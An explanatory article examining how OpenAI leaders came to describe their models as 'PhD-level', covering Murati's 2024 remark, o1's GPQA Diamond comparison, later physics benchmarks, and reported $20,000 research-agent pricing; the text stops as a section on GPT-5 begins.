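# How OpenAI's leaders came to call their models "PhD-level," from Murati to GPT-5

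## Mira Murati's 2024 comparison of GPT models to schoolchildren and PhDs

Leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began calling their AI models "PhD-level" in 2024. One of the earliest and most repeated uses of the label came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who told an audience that June to expect PhD intelligence "for specific tasks." By August 2025, chief executive Sam Altman was telling journalists that the company's new model, GPT-5, "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic" (Fortune, 2025). Murati's limit to specific tasks was gone by then, and the evidence behind the label had changed more than once.

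OpenAI, which started as a non-profit, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Its best-known products run on a numbered series of language models called GPTs. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. As The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains, the model receives a passage with the last word missing during training and gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Further training, much of it on people's ratings of answers, turns the model into a chatbot. Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which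 are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored by the share of correct answers. They also give models exams written for people, such as the bar exam, which encourages people to compare the models with students.

A PhD certifies the ability to do original research, which such exams mostly don't test. Doctoral students in the United States typically take qualifying exams in their first years, but passing only allows them to continue. To earn the degree, they must write a dissertation that examiners accept as an original contribution to the field. "PhD-level" could therefore mean knowing what a doctoral student has to know, or being able to do the research. Exam scores mainly measure that knowledge and provide little evidence of research ability.

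Murati is an engineer who grew up in Albania, took a bachelor's degree at Dartmouth College, worked at Tesla and joined OpenAI in 2018. She led its technical work when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and was briefly interim chief executive a year later, when the board ousted Altman for five days. She announced her resignation on 25 September 2024 (Brice, *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down*, 2024), so other people made the later claims about PhD-level models.

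### The talk at Dartmouth

On 8 June 2024 Murati returned to Dartmouth's Thayer School of Engineering, the day before the college gave her an honorary degree. About 200 people came, according to the school's own report, *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024). Jeffrey Blackburn, a Dartmouth trustee and former Amazon executive, interviewed her.

Larsen (2024), in *GPT-5 will have 'Ph.D.-level' intelligence*, quotes the comparison most fully. Murati was describing what she called "the trajectory of improvement." Systems like GPT-3, she said, "were maybe toddler-level intelligence." Systems like GPT-4 "are more like smart high-schooler intelligence." And "in the next couple of years" she saw "Ph.D. intelligence for specific tasks." (The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* transcribes the last phrase as "PhD-level intelligence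 for specific tasks." Either way, the qualifier is there.)

Blackburn asked whether Murati meant within the next year. She nodded, then said, "A year and a half, let's say," which would be about December 2025. She also said that current systems were "human-level in specific tasks" but that "in a lot of tasks, they're not."

Murati's comparison was an analogy for the speed of progress. In the remarks the press quoted, she named no task, subject or test, so a listener in December 2025 could not have checked whether she was right.

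Murati had earlier compared the models to interns. In a conversation published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, she told Martin Casado, a partner there, that "at most tasks, we're at intern level," and immediately added, "The issue is reliability." An intern has a job to finish, so the comparison raises the question of whether anyone can trust the work. A comparison to a stage of schooling leaves that question out, because schools grade people on what they can do on the day of the test.

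### From "specific tasks" to GPT-5

The remark spread twelve days later, when an X account called Tsarathustra posted a clip of it. According to the caption, which Larsen reproduces, "the next gen, to be released in a year and a half," would be PhD-level. The caption left out Murati's words "for specific tasks" and turned her rough date for a capability into the release date of a product.

Larsen's headline then gave the product a name. His article introduces her words as a description of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although "GPT-5" appears nowhere in the words he quotes. The inference was natural enough, since she had just gone through GPT-3 and GPT-4 and the next number is five. But it led him to conclude that GPT-5 might not arrive until late 2025 or early 2026. A Mashable story, which This Week Health passed on to its readers, went a step further with the headline *OpenAI's GPT-5 Pushed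 Back To Late 2025, But Promises Ph.D.-Level Abilities*. Now there was a delay as well, measured against earlier dates that Larsen describes as rumours and reports. (GPT-5 came out in August 2025, earlier than either article expected.)

Both articles kept the qualifier further down. Larsen writes that the PhD comparison covers only some tasks, and the Mashable summary makes the same point. But the headlines and the caption, the parts most people see, left it out. Other coverage kept it prominent. The Decoder's headline had AI reaching PhD level "in certain fields," and Golec's opening paragraph included "for specific tasks."

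### The same ladder elsewhere

Like Murati, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, compared models to students in June 2024. He was on stage in Los Angeles with the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman. Windows Central's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott says early previews of newer AI models surpass* embeds a clip of the talk dated 5 June, three days before Murati's Dartmouth appearance. Scott said that GPT-4 and its generation could match high school students on AP exams, the college-level tests that American schools offer. Based on early previews, he thought the next generation might pass PhD qualifying exams.

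Scott's claim is narrower than Murati's, and better because he named the exam. He also played it down, saying "It probably sounds like a bigger deal than it actually is," according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott says next-gen AI models could pass PhD qualifying* (2024). He added that a perfect AP biology score might impress people without proving that the model was useful. The press treated his remarks much as it later treated Murati's. Digital Trends' *GPT-5 to take AI forward in these two important ways* turned them into news about GPT-5.

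Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most elaborate version of the comparison in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, released on 4 June 2024. He matched GPT-2 with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler. Models had improved steadily as their developers used more computing power and found more efficient algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected those two factors together to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, roughly as much as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If that growth produced another gain as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, he argued, the result could be "models as smart as PhDs or experts."

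| Model | Murati | Scott | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | – | – | preschooler |
| GPT-3 | toddler | – | elementary schooler |
| GPT-4 | smart high-schooler | high school student, on AP exams | smart high-schooler |
| Next generation | PhD, for specific tasks | might pass PhD qualifying exams | as smart as PhDs or experts |

The dates do not show who took the idea from whom, if anyone did. In the GPT-3 row, two people who had worked at OpenAI disagree about the model's level. One compared it to a toddler, who is learning to talk, and the other to an elementary schooler, who can read and add. Nobody could settle which is right, because there is no procedure for assigning a model to either stage.

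### A doctorate in OpenAI's own scale

A month after Murati spoke at Dartmouth, the PhD comparison appeared in a more official setting, a five-level scale of progress toward AGI. OpenAI's leaders presented the scale to staff on 9 July 2024, and Bloomberg reported it on 11 July, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI placed itself at the first level, chatbots, and believed it was about to reach the second, "Reasoners." The third level is "Agents," which can spend several days acting for a user. The fourth is systems that produce innovations, and the fifth is systems that do the work of an entire organisation.

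The Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral describes Reasoners as systems that can do "basic problem-solving tasks" as well as a person with a doctorate-level education and no access to tools. That wording is Bloomberg's, in a passage that draws on an OpenAI spokesman. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) summarizes the second level in the company document that Bloomberg reproduced as just "human-level problem-solving."

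The definition sets a lower bar than its mention of a doctorate suggests. The tasks are basic, and the person has no tools, which presumably rules out a search engine or a calculator. The person therefore has to work from memory, while the system has trained on a large part of the internet. The doctorate indicates only how educated the person is. The definition doesn't cover research, which a doctorate trains people to do, and discovery belongs to level four.

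OpenAI also didn't publish a test for reaching the level, and it called the whole scale a work in progress. Axios suspected that AI companies were "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another," since human-level problem-solving might prove as hard to specify as AGI. Goldman's *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (2024) pointed out that none of the levels mentions AGI, the goal they supposedly lead to. In September, Altman said that o1, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering, was taking the company to the beginning of level two (Axios, *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024).

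### What exam results can support

Aschenbrenner makes a good case for the school comparison, and a better one than Murati did. Exam scores had risen quickly. GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high school students on the SAT and the AP exams. On MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school competitions, GPT-3 solved about 5% in 2021; the best models reached 50% by the middle of 2022 and over 90% by 2024. The economist Bryan Caplan gave GPT-3.5 a D on his midterm and bet that no AI would earn an A before 2029. GPT-4 earned one within about three months. Hardly any lay listeners know what 5% on MATH means. The analogy works as a way to tell them that progress was quick and would probably continue, because they all know the difference between a small child and a clever seventeen-year-old.

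There is still disagreement over how much of the rise comes from learning and how much from memorization. Aschenbrenner says the laboratories work hard to keep test questions out of their training data. The Yale Review cites a programming benchmark on which GPT-4 did very well with problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse with later ones.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that a school stage implies a set of abilities that tend to arrive together in people but not in models. You can infer, for example, that an eleventh grader counts reliably, follows instructions and can order her own lunch. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique of Aschenbrenner for the site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) notes that a typical high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief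 or suggest glue to thicken pizza sauce. Models at the time could write such a list, but they had also invented cases and suggested glue. Kannegieter argues that placing people and models on one axis hides these differences.

Several of Kannegieter's other examples are out of date. He wrote that language models could not reason, citing their failures at long arithmetic and abstract puzzles, where later models are far stronger. But model performance has remained uneven. The Yale Review describes 2025 work in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail to simple word problems, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. An economist who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems, reports in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* that AI could outperform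 PhDs in the relevant field on one question and then do worse than third-graders on the next.

Aschenbrenner anticipated the objection. He calls the comparison "difficult and flawed," grants that GPT-4 was uneven, and attributes most of its gaps to fixable restrictions on how people used the model. But his own evidence shows how hard the stages are to define. The paper that introduced MATH reports that a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40% on the test. By 2024 the best models were scoring more than twice that on its high-school problems. Whether this puts them at the level of a high-schooler or beyond a PhD student depends on whether they are judged by the students the test was written for or by the people who took it.

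Murati partly addresses this with the qualifier "for specific tasks." She acknowledges that the models' abilities are uneven and predicts only that they will match a PhD in places. But software has outdone people with doctorates at specific tasks for decades, starting with arithmetic, so her claim is informative only if someone names the tasks.

Will Elliott, a Dartmouth student, wanted Blackburn to press her on that. His guest column in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, is mostly about another remark from the same talk, that some creative jobs perhaps "shouldn't have been there in the first place." But he also asks what reaching PhD-level intelligence would mean, and answers that it "apparently" means a higher score on 448 multiple-choice questions. He too leaves out "for specific tasks," and he has her promising the level "soon." His description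 of the test fits GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search won't give away the answers. Murati had not mentioned GPQA in the remarks that the press quoted, so Elliott was guessing, but three months later OpenAI did compare o1 with people with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a subset of those questions.

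## The September 2024 test of o1 against people with PhDs

When OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, it compared the model's score on a specific test with the scores of people with PhDs who had taken the same test. Murati's comparison in June had been only an analogy.

GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, starts answering immediately. o1, which OpenAI calls a reasoning model, first writes a "chain of thought," a long intermediate text in which it can split a problem into steps, identify errors and try another approach. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a training program rewards the reasoning that works. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the research post that accompanied the launch, reports that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning about each question.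 OpenAI's safety report on the model (2024) describes a transition from "fast, intuitive thinking" to also using "slower, more deliberate reasoning."

Developers pay for all of o1's chain of thought, though users see only a summary of it, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. The version of o1 on sale that September cost $60 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while GPT-4o cost $15. It was also slower, and people who compared the two still preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

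### Two claims on one day

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two accounts that made slightly different claims. OpenAI (2024) wrote in the product announcement that, on hard science benchmarks, its next model update "performs similarly to PhD students," who are still working towards the degree. In the research post, it wrote that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, which puts the model ahead of people who already hold the degree.

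Both sentences describe o1 itself, the "next model update," which OpenAI was still developing and released in December. Customers that day got o1-preview, an early version, and a smaller model called o1-mini. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI’s new o1 models push AI to PhD-level intelligence* applied the comparison with students to the models launched that day, and its headline presented a result on benchmark tasks as a general level of intelligence. Confusing the versions did little harm, because o1-preview also scored higher than OpenAI's experts.

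The product announcement is also imprecise about its mathematics scores. It gives scores of 83% for the new model and 13% for GPT-4o on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table in the research post shows that both scores come from a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem. With a single attempt, o1 scored 74%. The scoring method made little difference on GPQA Diamond, where o1 scored 78.0% by majority vote and 77.3% with one attempt. The o1 launch scores that follow are all for single attempts.

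### The questions and the people

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. One sample question that the testing company Vals AI reprints in *GPQA Diamond* (2026) gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. To answer it, you need to know that a short-lived state has a spread of energies, roughly equal to Planck's constant divided by 2π times the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that spread is less than a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one of the four options is larger.

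In trials by the test's creators, experts in the field got 65% of the questions right, and skilled people from outside the field got 34% right with full access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs, and they scored just under 70%. That figure appears in neither the text of the research post nor its table of results. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the human score as about 69%. OpenAI also didn't disclose in the post how many experts it recruited, what their fields were, how much time they had or whether they could search the web.

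Most importantly, OpenAI didn't say whether physicists answered the physics questions. A chemist answering questions on quantum mechanics would count as a skilled outsider, and in the test creators' trials, outsiders did about half as well as experts. If some of OpenAI's recruits answered questions outside their fields, 70% understates how well people with PhDs can do in their own.

LabIndex, another site that compiles scores, gives expert accuracy on the Diamond questions as 81.3%, which would put o1 behind the experts. That figure overstates how well experts do, because the team behind GPQA mostly chose Diamond questions that experts had answered correctly. In a post on NYU's website, one of GPQA's creators (apparently David Rein, the first-named author) explains that the team kept a question only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly, or if one did and the other had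 made a clear mistake. The answers of OpenAI's recruits played no part in that selection, so in this respect OpenAI's comparison is fairer.

### Where o1 gained its lead

| Correct answers, one attempt | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 40.2% | 61.6% | 50.6% |
| o1-preview | 89.4% | 59.9% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 92.8% | 64.7% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| OpenAI's experts | – | – | – | just under 70% |

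o1 answered about 15 more of the 198 questions correctly than the experts did. Vals AI later ran its own test of o1 and got 73.2%, which would cut the lead to about seven questions. Part of the difference between OpenAI's score and Vals AI's may come from the settings, because OpenAI generally tested o1 with the maximum amount of thinking.

o1's overall lead came from physics. The overall score is an average of the three subjects, weighted by the number of questions in each, so OpenAI's figures imply that the test had about 86 questions in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. o1 therefore got about 80 right in physics, 60 in chemistry and 13 in biology. Without physics, its score falls to about 65%, below the experts' overall figure.

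o1 was excellent at physics questions but got more than a third of the chemistry questions wrong, a wide gap that a single "PhD-level" figure obscures. OpenAI's text and table contain no expert scores by subject, so this doesn't show that o1 did worse than chemists. The experts may have found the chemistry questions just as hard.

### What multiple-choice accuracy can show about research

OpenAI wrote that the result did not imply that o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects," only that it was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve." That is a fair reading of the evidence, and far more modest than the headline about PhD-level intelligence.

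GPQA's questions require graduate-level knowledge and often several steps of reasoning, and the rise from GPT-4o's 51% to o1's 77% is much too large to be luck. But whoever wrote each question had already done a good part of a researcher's work by picking the problem and making sure it had one answer. The question also lists that answer next to three wrong ones, so a solver can sometimes find it just by ruling out the others. One expert who checked a quantum computing question for GPQA's creators liked the question but raised this point.

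Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried o1 on tasks closer to research. The technology site The Stack describes three of them. Given a vaguely worded query, o1 found the right theorem in the literature and applied it well, where an earlier model had produced "hallucinated nonsense." Asked to start translating a result into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, it broke the job into sensible parts. It did worse on a harder problem. Tao wrote that o1 could reach a correct solution with "a lot of hints and prodding," but did not come up with the key ideas itself and made some serious mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2024). He compared working with it to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student."

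Tao's verdict is compatible with OpenAI's, because he judged o1 as a junior collaborator while OpenAI judged it by its answers to exam questions.

He soon apologised for the phrase, because it seemed to rank human students on a single fixed scale. Helping with an existing project is a "relatively minor" part of graduate study, he wrote, and a student who is poor at it may succeed through creativity, independence or curiosity. Students also improve over the years, while an individual model has no real capacity for long-term growth. The apology is a better criticism of the PhD comparison than the original remark, because a doctorate is a period of training and much of its purpose is to change the student.

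Tao had also predicted that one or two more rounds of improvement might bring models to the level of a competent graduate student and make them useful in research. This prediction held up well. He told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that AI "really started being useful" in 2025. At a conference in March 2026 he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because they now save more time than they waste. OpenAI Academy's *Terence Tao* (2026), OpenAI's own report of the talk, adds that he found them useful assistants but not peers. Within months, AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize.

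### GPQA Diamond after o1

Scores on GPQA Diamond kept rising until the test stopped being useful. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 88.4% for GPT-5 pro, a version that reasons for longer. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured 84.5% for GPT-5 in its own runs. It found no significant gap between reported and measured scores for any of the eight developers it checked, so the developers do not seem to have inflated their results on this test.

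By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, first with a score of 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already dropped the test from its main index on 4 September because the best models all scored close to the maximum, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models for the same reason.

The last few points may not measure science. The post on NYU's website says that some Diamond questions probably contain mistakes, and that beyond some point a rising score increasingly means that a model is "getting better at predicting the mistakes question writers are making." LabIndex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or some 16, may be invalid. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra must have given the expected answer to at least half of the faulty questions. A knowledgeable reader can often tell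 what the writer of a badly worded question meant, but few people would call that doctoral ability.

### From exam questions to research problems

Physicists have meanwhile built harder tests from their own work. An early one, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), contains 57 new problems ranging from undergraduate to research level. In February 2025, o1 and the other models tested left most of the research-level problems unsolved. The paper concluded that the best models were "still of limited use for researchers."

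Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The agent (a model with tools, working without human help) has to produce a number or sequence of numbers that nobody could guess, rather than choose from a list of options. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right with web access, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation, and 46 without it.

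One problem concerns a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find a paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically, taking care at points where they break down. One of that paper's authors needed about a day. Two weaker models found the right formulas but didn't adapt them to four dimensions.

Chandra and colleagues at first thought that Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they checked with the specialists again, they found that Astra's answers were correct and the human solutions contained the errors. They ran each agent only once, so small differences between scores mean little, and some contributors had used AI when working out the answers. Neither point much weakens a result of 49 out of 50.

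This is much stronger evidence for a "PhD-level" label than GPQA Diamond provided. Supervisors often ask graduate students who are starting research to adapt a published calculation to a new case, and the result is sometimes publishable. Chandra and colleagues now advise against setting such problems as first research projects unless everyone understands that the student is doing them for practice.

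They don't conclude that the agents can do physics research on their own. A concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and found a way to make that question calculable. In their experience, agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the original proves too hard. They acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other researchers' experiences may differ.

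*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) presents 56 tasks that 42 physicists, some of them still PhD students, drew from their own research projects. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An AI agent gets the kind of brief a supervisor might give at the start of a project, with no method specified. It then has to review the literature, plan and carry out the work, and write a paper. To pass, its numerical results must be correct and the paper, which another AI model checks, must meet every requirement the task's author considers essential. Each of the 26 agent set-ups tried every task three times, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts (27%).

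GPT-6 Astra also took this test, and physicists reviewed all 168 of its attempts by hand to see what had gone wrong. They more often found that its reasoning was not rigorous enough, or that it lacked the intuition of someone who has worked in the field, than that it had gaps in its knowledge of physics.

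## Reports of PhD-level agents and what they would cost, December 2024 to June 2025

In December 2024, a Bloomberg interviewer asked OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, about a report that the company had discussed charging $2,000 a month for its AI products. ChatGPT subscriptions then cost $20 a month, or $200 for the new Pro plan. "I want the door open to everything," Friar replied in the interview, which The Star published as *OpenAI CFO thinks business users will pay thousands monthly for AI tools*. She said there were certainly cases where such a price would make sense if the software was "literally a Ph.D.-level assistant for anything that I'm doing."

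Those are an executive's own words, but they describe a product she was imagining. She used "Ph.D.-level" to mean how useful an assistant might be, without referring to any exam. Her "anything that I'm doing" is also far broader than Murati's "specific tasks" six months earlier.

Friar suggested that OpenAI could charge customers according to what they gained, giving the example of a lawyer with a "paralegal at their fingertips." To find a fair price, she would ask what the customer would otherwise have spent on hiring people, which she called the "replacement cost." On that reasoning, OpenAI could justify a higher price by comparing its model to a person with a PhD than to a paralegal, who usually costs less to hire.

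### The "super-agents" of January 2025

Axios was the next to use the label. On 19 January 2025, its *Behind the Curtain* column reported that a top company, "possibly OpenAI," would within weeks announce a breakthrough that "unleashes Ph.D.-level super-agents to do complex human tasks." Axios relied on unnamed people in AI companies and the government, but didn't attribute the "Ph.D.-level" phrase to any of them. Its examples were useful tasks that don't require a doctorate: writing payment software, analysing an investment and planning a company retreat.

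Axios warned that the AI world is "full of hype" and that agents would fail commercially if they kept making things up. It also reported that Altman would brief US officials behind closed doors on 30 January. Tech.co's *US Officials Get Closed Door Unveiling of OpenAI Super Agents* combined the two items and said that the officials would "meet" OpenAI's PhD-level agents, omitting Axios' "possibly."

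On 20 January Altman wrote on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and told people to cut their expectations "100x." *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) presents this as a reply to a rumour that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, though it looks like a reply to Axios. "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," Altman wrote. In the words Nolan quotes, he promised "cool stuff" but neither confirmed nor denied that PhD-level agents were coming.

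A reporter for Politico's technology newsletter attended the briefing, along with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Mike Rounds and the White House adviser Lynne Parker, according to *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025). Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, demonstrated deep research, a tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. He asked it to help an imaginary Senate aide prepare for a hearing on Albert Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. The tool summarized Einstein's background and personality and suggested five questions for a senator to ask, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*.

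This was probably the product behind the Axios story, since one of Axios' unnamed insiders had praised "the ability to do deep research." Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, found the event "wholly unimpressive" and thought other labs had already shown the same technology. Google had indeed released a similar tool with the same name in December.

OpenAI made a humbler comparison when it released the tool on 2 February, promising reports "at the level of a research analyst" in *Introducing deep research* (2025). It reported a score of 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 9.1% for o1, though only deep research could browse the web and run code. It also acknowledged that the tool sometimes invented facts, might mistake rumours for authoritative information and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

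Altman was less restrained. "This is like a superpower; experts on demand!" he wrote on X, adding that it could do tasks that would "cost hundreds of dollars" (The Washington Times, 2025). Pro subscribers could run 100 queries a month for their $200, so a report cost as little as $2, far below Friar's replacement cost.

### The $20,000 agent

On 5 March 2025 the technology news site The Information published a story headlined *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*. It reported that OpenAI executives had told "some investors" they planned to sell three kinds of agent, according to one unnamed person who had spoken with executives. Forth quotes this passage, the main one in the story, in *Has OpenAI reframed the anchor price for AI?*

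| Agent | Price per month | Price per year | Multiple of the $200 Pro plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| For "high-income knowledge workers" | $2,000 | $24,000 | 10 |
| For software development | $10,000 | $120,000 | 50 |
| For PhD-level research | $20,000 | $240,000 | 100 |

The Information hedged the two higher prices, writing that the developer agent would cost "possibly" $10,000 and that the research agent "could cost" $20,000. Retellings dropped some of this caution. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly prepares to launch AI agents*, for example, stated that OpenAI "will introduce" agents at the three prices. The Information's passage doesn't quote any executive using the term "PhD-level," so the wording may have come from the source or the reporters.

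The planned price is evidence of what OpenAI hoped to charge, but very weak evidence of what the agent could do. OpenAI had not released a research agent at that price for anyone to test.

The same unnamed person said that OpenAI expected agents to bring in 20% to 25% of its revenue in the long run. The Decoder also reported that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, had committed $3 billion to OpenAI's agents that year. In its original announcement, SoftBank Group (2025) described a broader plan to spend $3 billion a year on "OpenAI's solutions" across its companies, including ordinary ChatGPT accounts for employees. The agents would draft documents, prepare financial reports and handle customer inquiries. The deal therefore showed that a large customer and close partner of OpenAI wanted to automate office work, but it didn't show demand for an artificial researcher.

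### What OpenAI sold instead

OpenAI does not appear to have publicly sold a PhD-level agent at the reported price of $20,000 a month, though a large company may have paid that much for something similar under a private contract. The research tool OpenAI did sell, deep research, became cheaper. It reached the $20 plan on 25 February 2025, a week before The Information's story, and free users got five queries a month from 24 April. In autumn 2026, the most expensive individual plan listed in OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* cost $500 a month.

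In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which was included in existing subscriptions and could use a computer to build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported in *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?* that the agent had four million weekly paying users around its launch and fewer than one million within a few months. A person with knowledge of the effort said people didn't quite know what to do with it.

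OpenAI also halved its forecast for 2025 agent revenue, to $1.4 billion. It expected about $13 billion in total revenue that year, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ballooning costs, falling API forecasts could ripple through AI partner stacks*, so agents would account for about 11%. That is roughly half the share the unnamed person had described, although that person's figure was for the long run.

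Some business customers may be paying the lowest of the three prices, which Sarah Friar defended in December 2024. Shortform's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on IPO, AI Rivalries, New Device* (2026), a summary of a June 2026 podcast interview, reports that clients often pay $2,000 or more a month per agent. This is a paraphrase, so it is weaker evidence than a quotation from Friar.

### Why research is a larger claim

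Researchers have to choose their own problems, which o1 did not have to do on GPQA Diamond. The blog post *Can an AI agent really do PhD level research?* makes a related objection to the $20,000 agent, arguing that AI is "compliant, not critical" and won't ask whether the research should be done at all. A supervisor would worry about a doctoral student who never questioned the project, though some employers would happily pay for compliance.

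Research also takes many steps, and mistakes accumulate. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and any uncaught error ruins the result. Its chance of a correct result is about 37% after 100 steps (0.99^100) and about 5% after 300. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, the chance after 100 steps rises to about 90%.

Real projects are more forgiving than this, because some errors are harmless and others are discovered later. The calculation still shows why a system can do extremely well on an exam but poorly on a long project, and why catching errors matters so much. A researcher has no answer key and must notice when something looks wrong. OpenAI admitted that deep research often misjudged its own certainty, which was a serious limitation for this kind of work because a system that can't identify its uncertain conclusions can't select the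 ones that need checking.

### Pay, value and marketing

Ars Technica, a technology news site, argued that "PhD-level" was largely a marketing label and compared the reported price with what PhD students earn. Commenters on Slashdot's *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents* compared it with the pay of postdocs, researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. One put their salaries at $60,000 to $120,000 a year, so the agent's annual price of $240,000 would pay for two to four. Another replied that benefits, office space and other expenses can more than double the cost of employing someone, which would bring the number down to one or two. These are anonymous estimates, but the comparison is fair because Friar had proposed replacement cost as a guide to prices.

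Defenders of the price answered that buyers should weigh it against what the agent adds. Srikrishnan Ganesan, chief executive of the software company Rocketlane, suggested in *OpenAI Mulls $20,000 Monthly Agent for PhD Level Research* that it might double the output of a scientist who costs $500,000 a year. If that scientist's work is worth $500,000, the agent would cover its annual price of $240,000 by raising output 48%.

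Software can also work without a break. At $20,000 a month, an agent in constant use would cost roughly $27 an hour over about 730 hours. The same amount spread over the 173 or so hours a person works in a month comes to about $116 an hour. A Slashdot reader who runs a laboratory wrote that GPT-4o was almost as good as a former technician at finding papers to support a hypothesis, and about 100 times faster.

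The hourly figure holds only if the buyer has enough useful work to keep the agent busy and somebody qualified to check the results. The calculation should also include the cost of the expert's time spent reviewing the agent's reports. The defence of the price is still reasonable, but it doesn't show that the agent is "PhD-level." Plenty of specialist software is worth $240,000 a year to a company without resembling a person with a PhD. Finding papers that support a hypothesis is also only a small part of testing one.

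Forth, who runs a pricing consultancy, thought the label was too vague to set a price by, because people with PhDs do so many different kinds of work. He was more impressed by the $20,000 figure as an "anchor," a price that buyers compare others against. He quoted a LinkedIn post by Egor Chirkunov, who argued that a $20,000 tier makes $10,000 and $2,000 look like bargains even if nobody buys it. The figure may also have reflected how expensive the models were to run. According to The Decoder, Altman had said that OpenAI was losing money even on the $200 plan. Both explanations could be true, and the public evidence doesn't settle how much either mattered.

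### Altman's remark in June 2025

In June Altman made his own PhD comparison on *Uncapped*, his brother Jack's podcast. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI can rival someone with a PhD* (Fore, 2025) quotes him as saying that "in some sense" AIs were like a top competitive programmer, could get top scores in the hardest mathematics competitions, or could do problems he would expect "an expert PhD in my field" to do.

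Altman was talking about problems, but the headline turned his remark into a comparison with a whole person. He mentioned the problems alongside programming and mathematics contests, where somebody else sets the task and can mark the answer, so his claim was closer to the o1 result than to the research agent that investors had reportedly heard about. He didn't say in the quoted remark which problems he meant or which model had solved them.

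Fore notes that earlier that month, Altman had said AI could already do the work of an entry-level employee. Both remarks could be true, given how uneven the models' abilities were. OpenAI later set a goal of building an automated "research intern."

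## Sam Altman's claims for GPT-5 and what OpenAI has said since

In June 2025, Altman compared AI to someone with a PhD only "in some sense," and only on certain problems. He dropped both qualifications in August. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and around the launch he made the comparison in three ways.

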